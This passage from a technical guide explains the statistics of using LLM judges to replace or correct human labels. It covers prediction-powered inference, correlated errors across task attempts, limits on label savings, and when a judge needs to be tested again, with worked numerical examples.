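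This study used 5,982 human labels, about 20 times the 300 produced when three people each label 100 items. That many labels makes sense for a public comparison of 54 judges, but a company with one judge and one domain would do better with either of the replacement tests, which also account for sampling error.

### Replacing some of the human work

A judge that passes a replacement test is roughly as good as one more person, but a panel's average rating is more reliable than one person's. It is therefore safer to have the judge replace only one human rating per item, as Ahmed and colleagues recommend.

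Alternatively, the judge can decide the items on which it is confident and leave the rest to people. We then need to know how often it is wrong on the items it decides. If people check a random sample of 59 of those items and find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If they find one error, they need a sample of 93 for the same conclusion.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) looks for the largest share of AI agents' task attempts that a judge can mark while keeping errors below a set limit. One standard method let the judge do 98% of the marking and was supposed to exceed the limit at most 5% of the time. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, it exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time.

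Several attempts at one task give less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. Suppose people check 60 attempts, six at each of ten tasks, and errors on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 checks are equivalent to only about $60/(1 + 5 \times 0.5) \approx 17$ independent ones. If people found no errors, they could conclude only that the error rate is below about 16%. The textbook corrections were so cautious that almost no automation passed at realistic numbers of tasks. It is better for people to check more tasks than more attempts at each one.

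### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

Some evaluations need only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people would call warm, rather than a verdict on each reply. Prediction-powered inference estimates that average from many judge labels and uses a few human labels to correct the estimate.

Suppose the judge calls 70% of 10,000 replies warm. People label 200 other replies, chosen at random, and call 60% of them warm, while the judge calls 72% of the same 200 warm. The judge's figure is 12 percentage points too high on these, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. This is below the human figure of 60% because the judge's labels suggest that the 200 replies were a little warmer than the 10,000.

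If the judge is poor, its suggestion that the sample was unusual is mostly noise. An improved version of the method therefore gives it a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{H} + \lambda(\bar{J}_{\text{large}} - \bar{J}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the human average on the 200 replies, and the two $\bar{J}$ terms are the judge's averages on the large set and on those 200. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is 58%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 59%. A useless judge gets a weight of zero, so the estimate uses only the human labels.

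The savings depend on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's labels and the human ones. With unlimited judge labels and the best weight, each human label is worth

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. For yes-or-no labels on randomly chosen items, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method can do better unless it also models how the labels depend on the content of each item. The next table applies the formula to correlations from earlier studies.

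| Criterion | Correlation with people | Worth of each human label |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (Contreras) | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Task quality in Indian languages (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.418 | 1.2 |
| Linguistic acceptability (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.207 | 1.04 |
| Deference (Contreras) | 0.14 | 1.02 |

For guardedness, 200 human scores would be as informative as about 310. For deference, the judge would save almost nothing.

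Noise in the human ratings also limits how many of them a judge can replace. If the ratings have a reliability of $R$, even a perfect judge makes each one worth at most $1/(1 - R)$ ratings used without a judge. For deference, where $R$ is 0.20, the limit is 1.25. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) accordingly recommends combining judge and human labels only where people would reach at least "substantial agreement". It also advises against using a judge if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2, where each human label is worth at most 1.25 labels used without a judge. Task quality, with a $\rho^2$ of $0.418^2 \approx 0.17$, would fall just below that threshold.

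The same guide requires at least 15 human labels, on items chosen at random. Researchers also mustn't improve the judge's prompt using the items they will later use to correct the judge. Otherwise the judge will look better on those items than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

The best way to use a fixed number of labels depends on the goal. If differences between items and noise between raters contribute equally to the variance of a single label, labelling 300 items once gives an average with half the variance of labelling 100 items three times. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites a similar result for comparing systems, which holds under certain assumptions when the labelling budget is large. But a replacement test needs several labels per item to measure how well people agree. A sensible plan is to collect three labels on each of about 100 items to test the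 judge, then one label on each new item used for correction.

### Why each chatbot needs its own labels

A correction based on one chatbot may be wrong for another. Suppose 60% of the replies from each of two chatbots, A and B, are good. The judge passes 90% of the good replies from both, but it passes 30% of A's bad replies and 50% of B's because B's are more polished. It therefore passes 66% of A's replies and 74% of B's.

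One common correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies, uses the judge's pass rates on good and bad replies. With the rates for chatbot A, it gives

$$A: \frac{0.66 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.60 \qquad B: \frac{0.74 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.73$$

The correction works for A but makes B look 13 percentage points better than it is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore treats comparisons between models as more fragile than estimates for one model. Labelling 200 replies from each of ten chatbots avoids this problem but takes 2,000 human labels.

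### At most a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The result applies when scores are yes-or-no and the judge agrees with the correct scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. For example, if a chatbot gives safe answers 90% of the time, the limit applies to any safety judge that agrees with the correct scores between 50% and 90% of the time.

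Within this limit, the number of human labels a judge can save depends on the kind of errors it makes. Suppose people call 90 of 100 answers safe, and the judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100.

| Judge's errors | Worth of each human label |
|---|---|
| Calls 10 safe answers unsafe | 1.8 |
| Calls 5 safe answers unsafe and 5 unsafe ones safe | 1.25 |
| Calls 2 safe answers unsafe and 8 unsafe ones safe | 1.08 |
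| Calls all 10 unsafe answers safe | 1.0 |

The third judge is the one from the first kappa example that missed 8 of 10 unsafe answers. It would save only about 7% of the human labels, despite its 90% agreement.

In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, using a judge mostly reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it evaluated. The main exception was when leading judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings a little.

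The limit is higher when judging is easier than the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label can be worth up to four labels used without a judge. Reference answers can make judging easier, as they did in the benchmark of scientific laws.

### When to test again

A pass applies only to the domain tested. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and correcting for all the comparisons together. Five domains with three raters each require 15 comparisons, and the correction requires p-values of about 0.015 or less, even if the judge does equally well against every rater. Ana's p-value of 0.024 would no longer be low enough. Passing with the same results would take about 120 items per domain instead of 100, for a total of 1,800 human labels. For hundreds of domains, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing a representative sample, but how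 to choose one remains an open problem.

A judge can also pass without representing minorities, like the one that always sided with the 60%. Omar and colleagues tested for this on DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety. Four judges passed with all the raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, including two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters. A failure may be due to too little data rather than a real mismatch, so it is a reason to collect more labels from that group before relying on the judge.

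A new version of the judge needs another test, since an update can make it much harsher or more lenient, as happened with Claude Sonnet on the Brazilian essays. The test requires no new human labels, because the new version can score the items that people have already labelled. But if developers keep adjusting the prompt until the judge passes on those items, they will need to have new ones labelled.

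A new version of the chatbot is more expensive to check, because people have to label its new replies. Old results can be badly misleading if the chatbot is now better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right and uses its own answers as the key. Chatbots A and B both get the same 80 right, but A gets 5 more right and B gets 15 more. The judge marks a chatbot wrong whenever it corrects one of the judge's mistakes, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although A actually got 85 right and B got 95.
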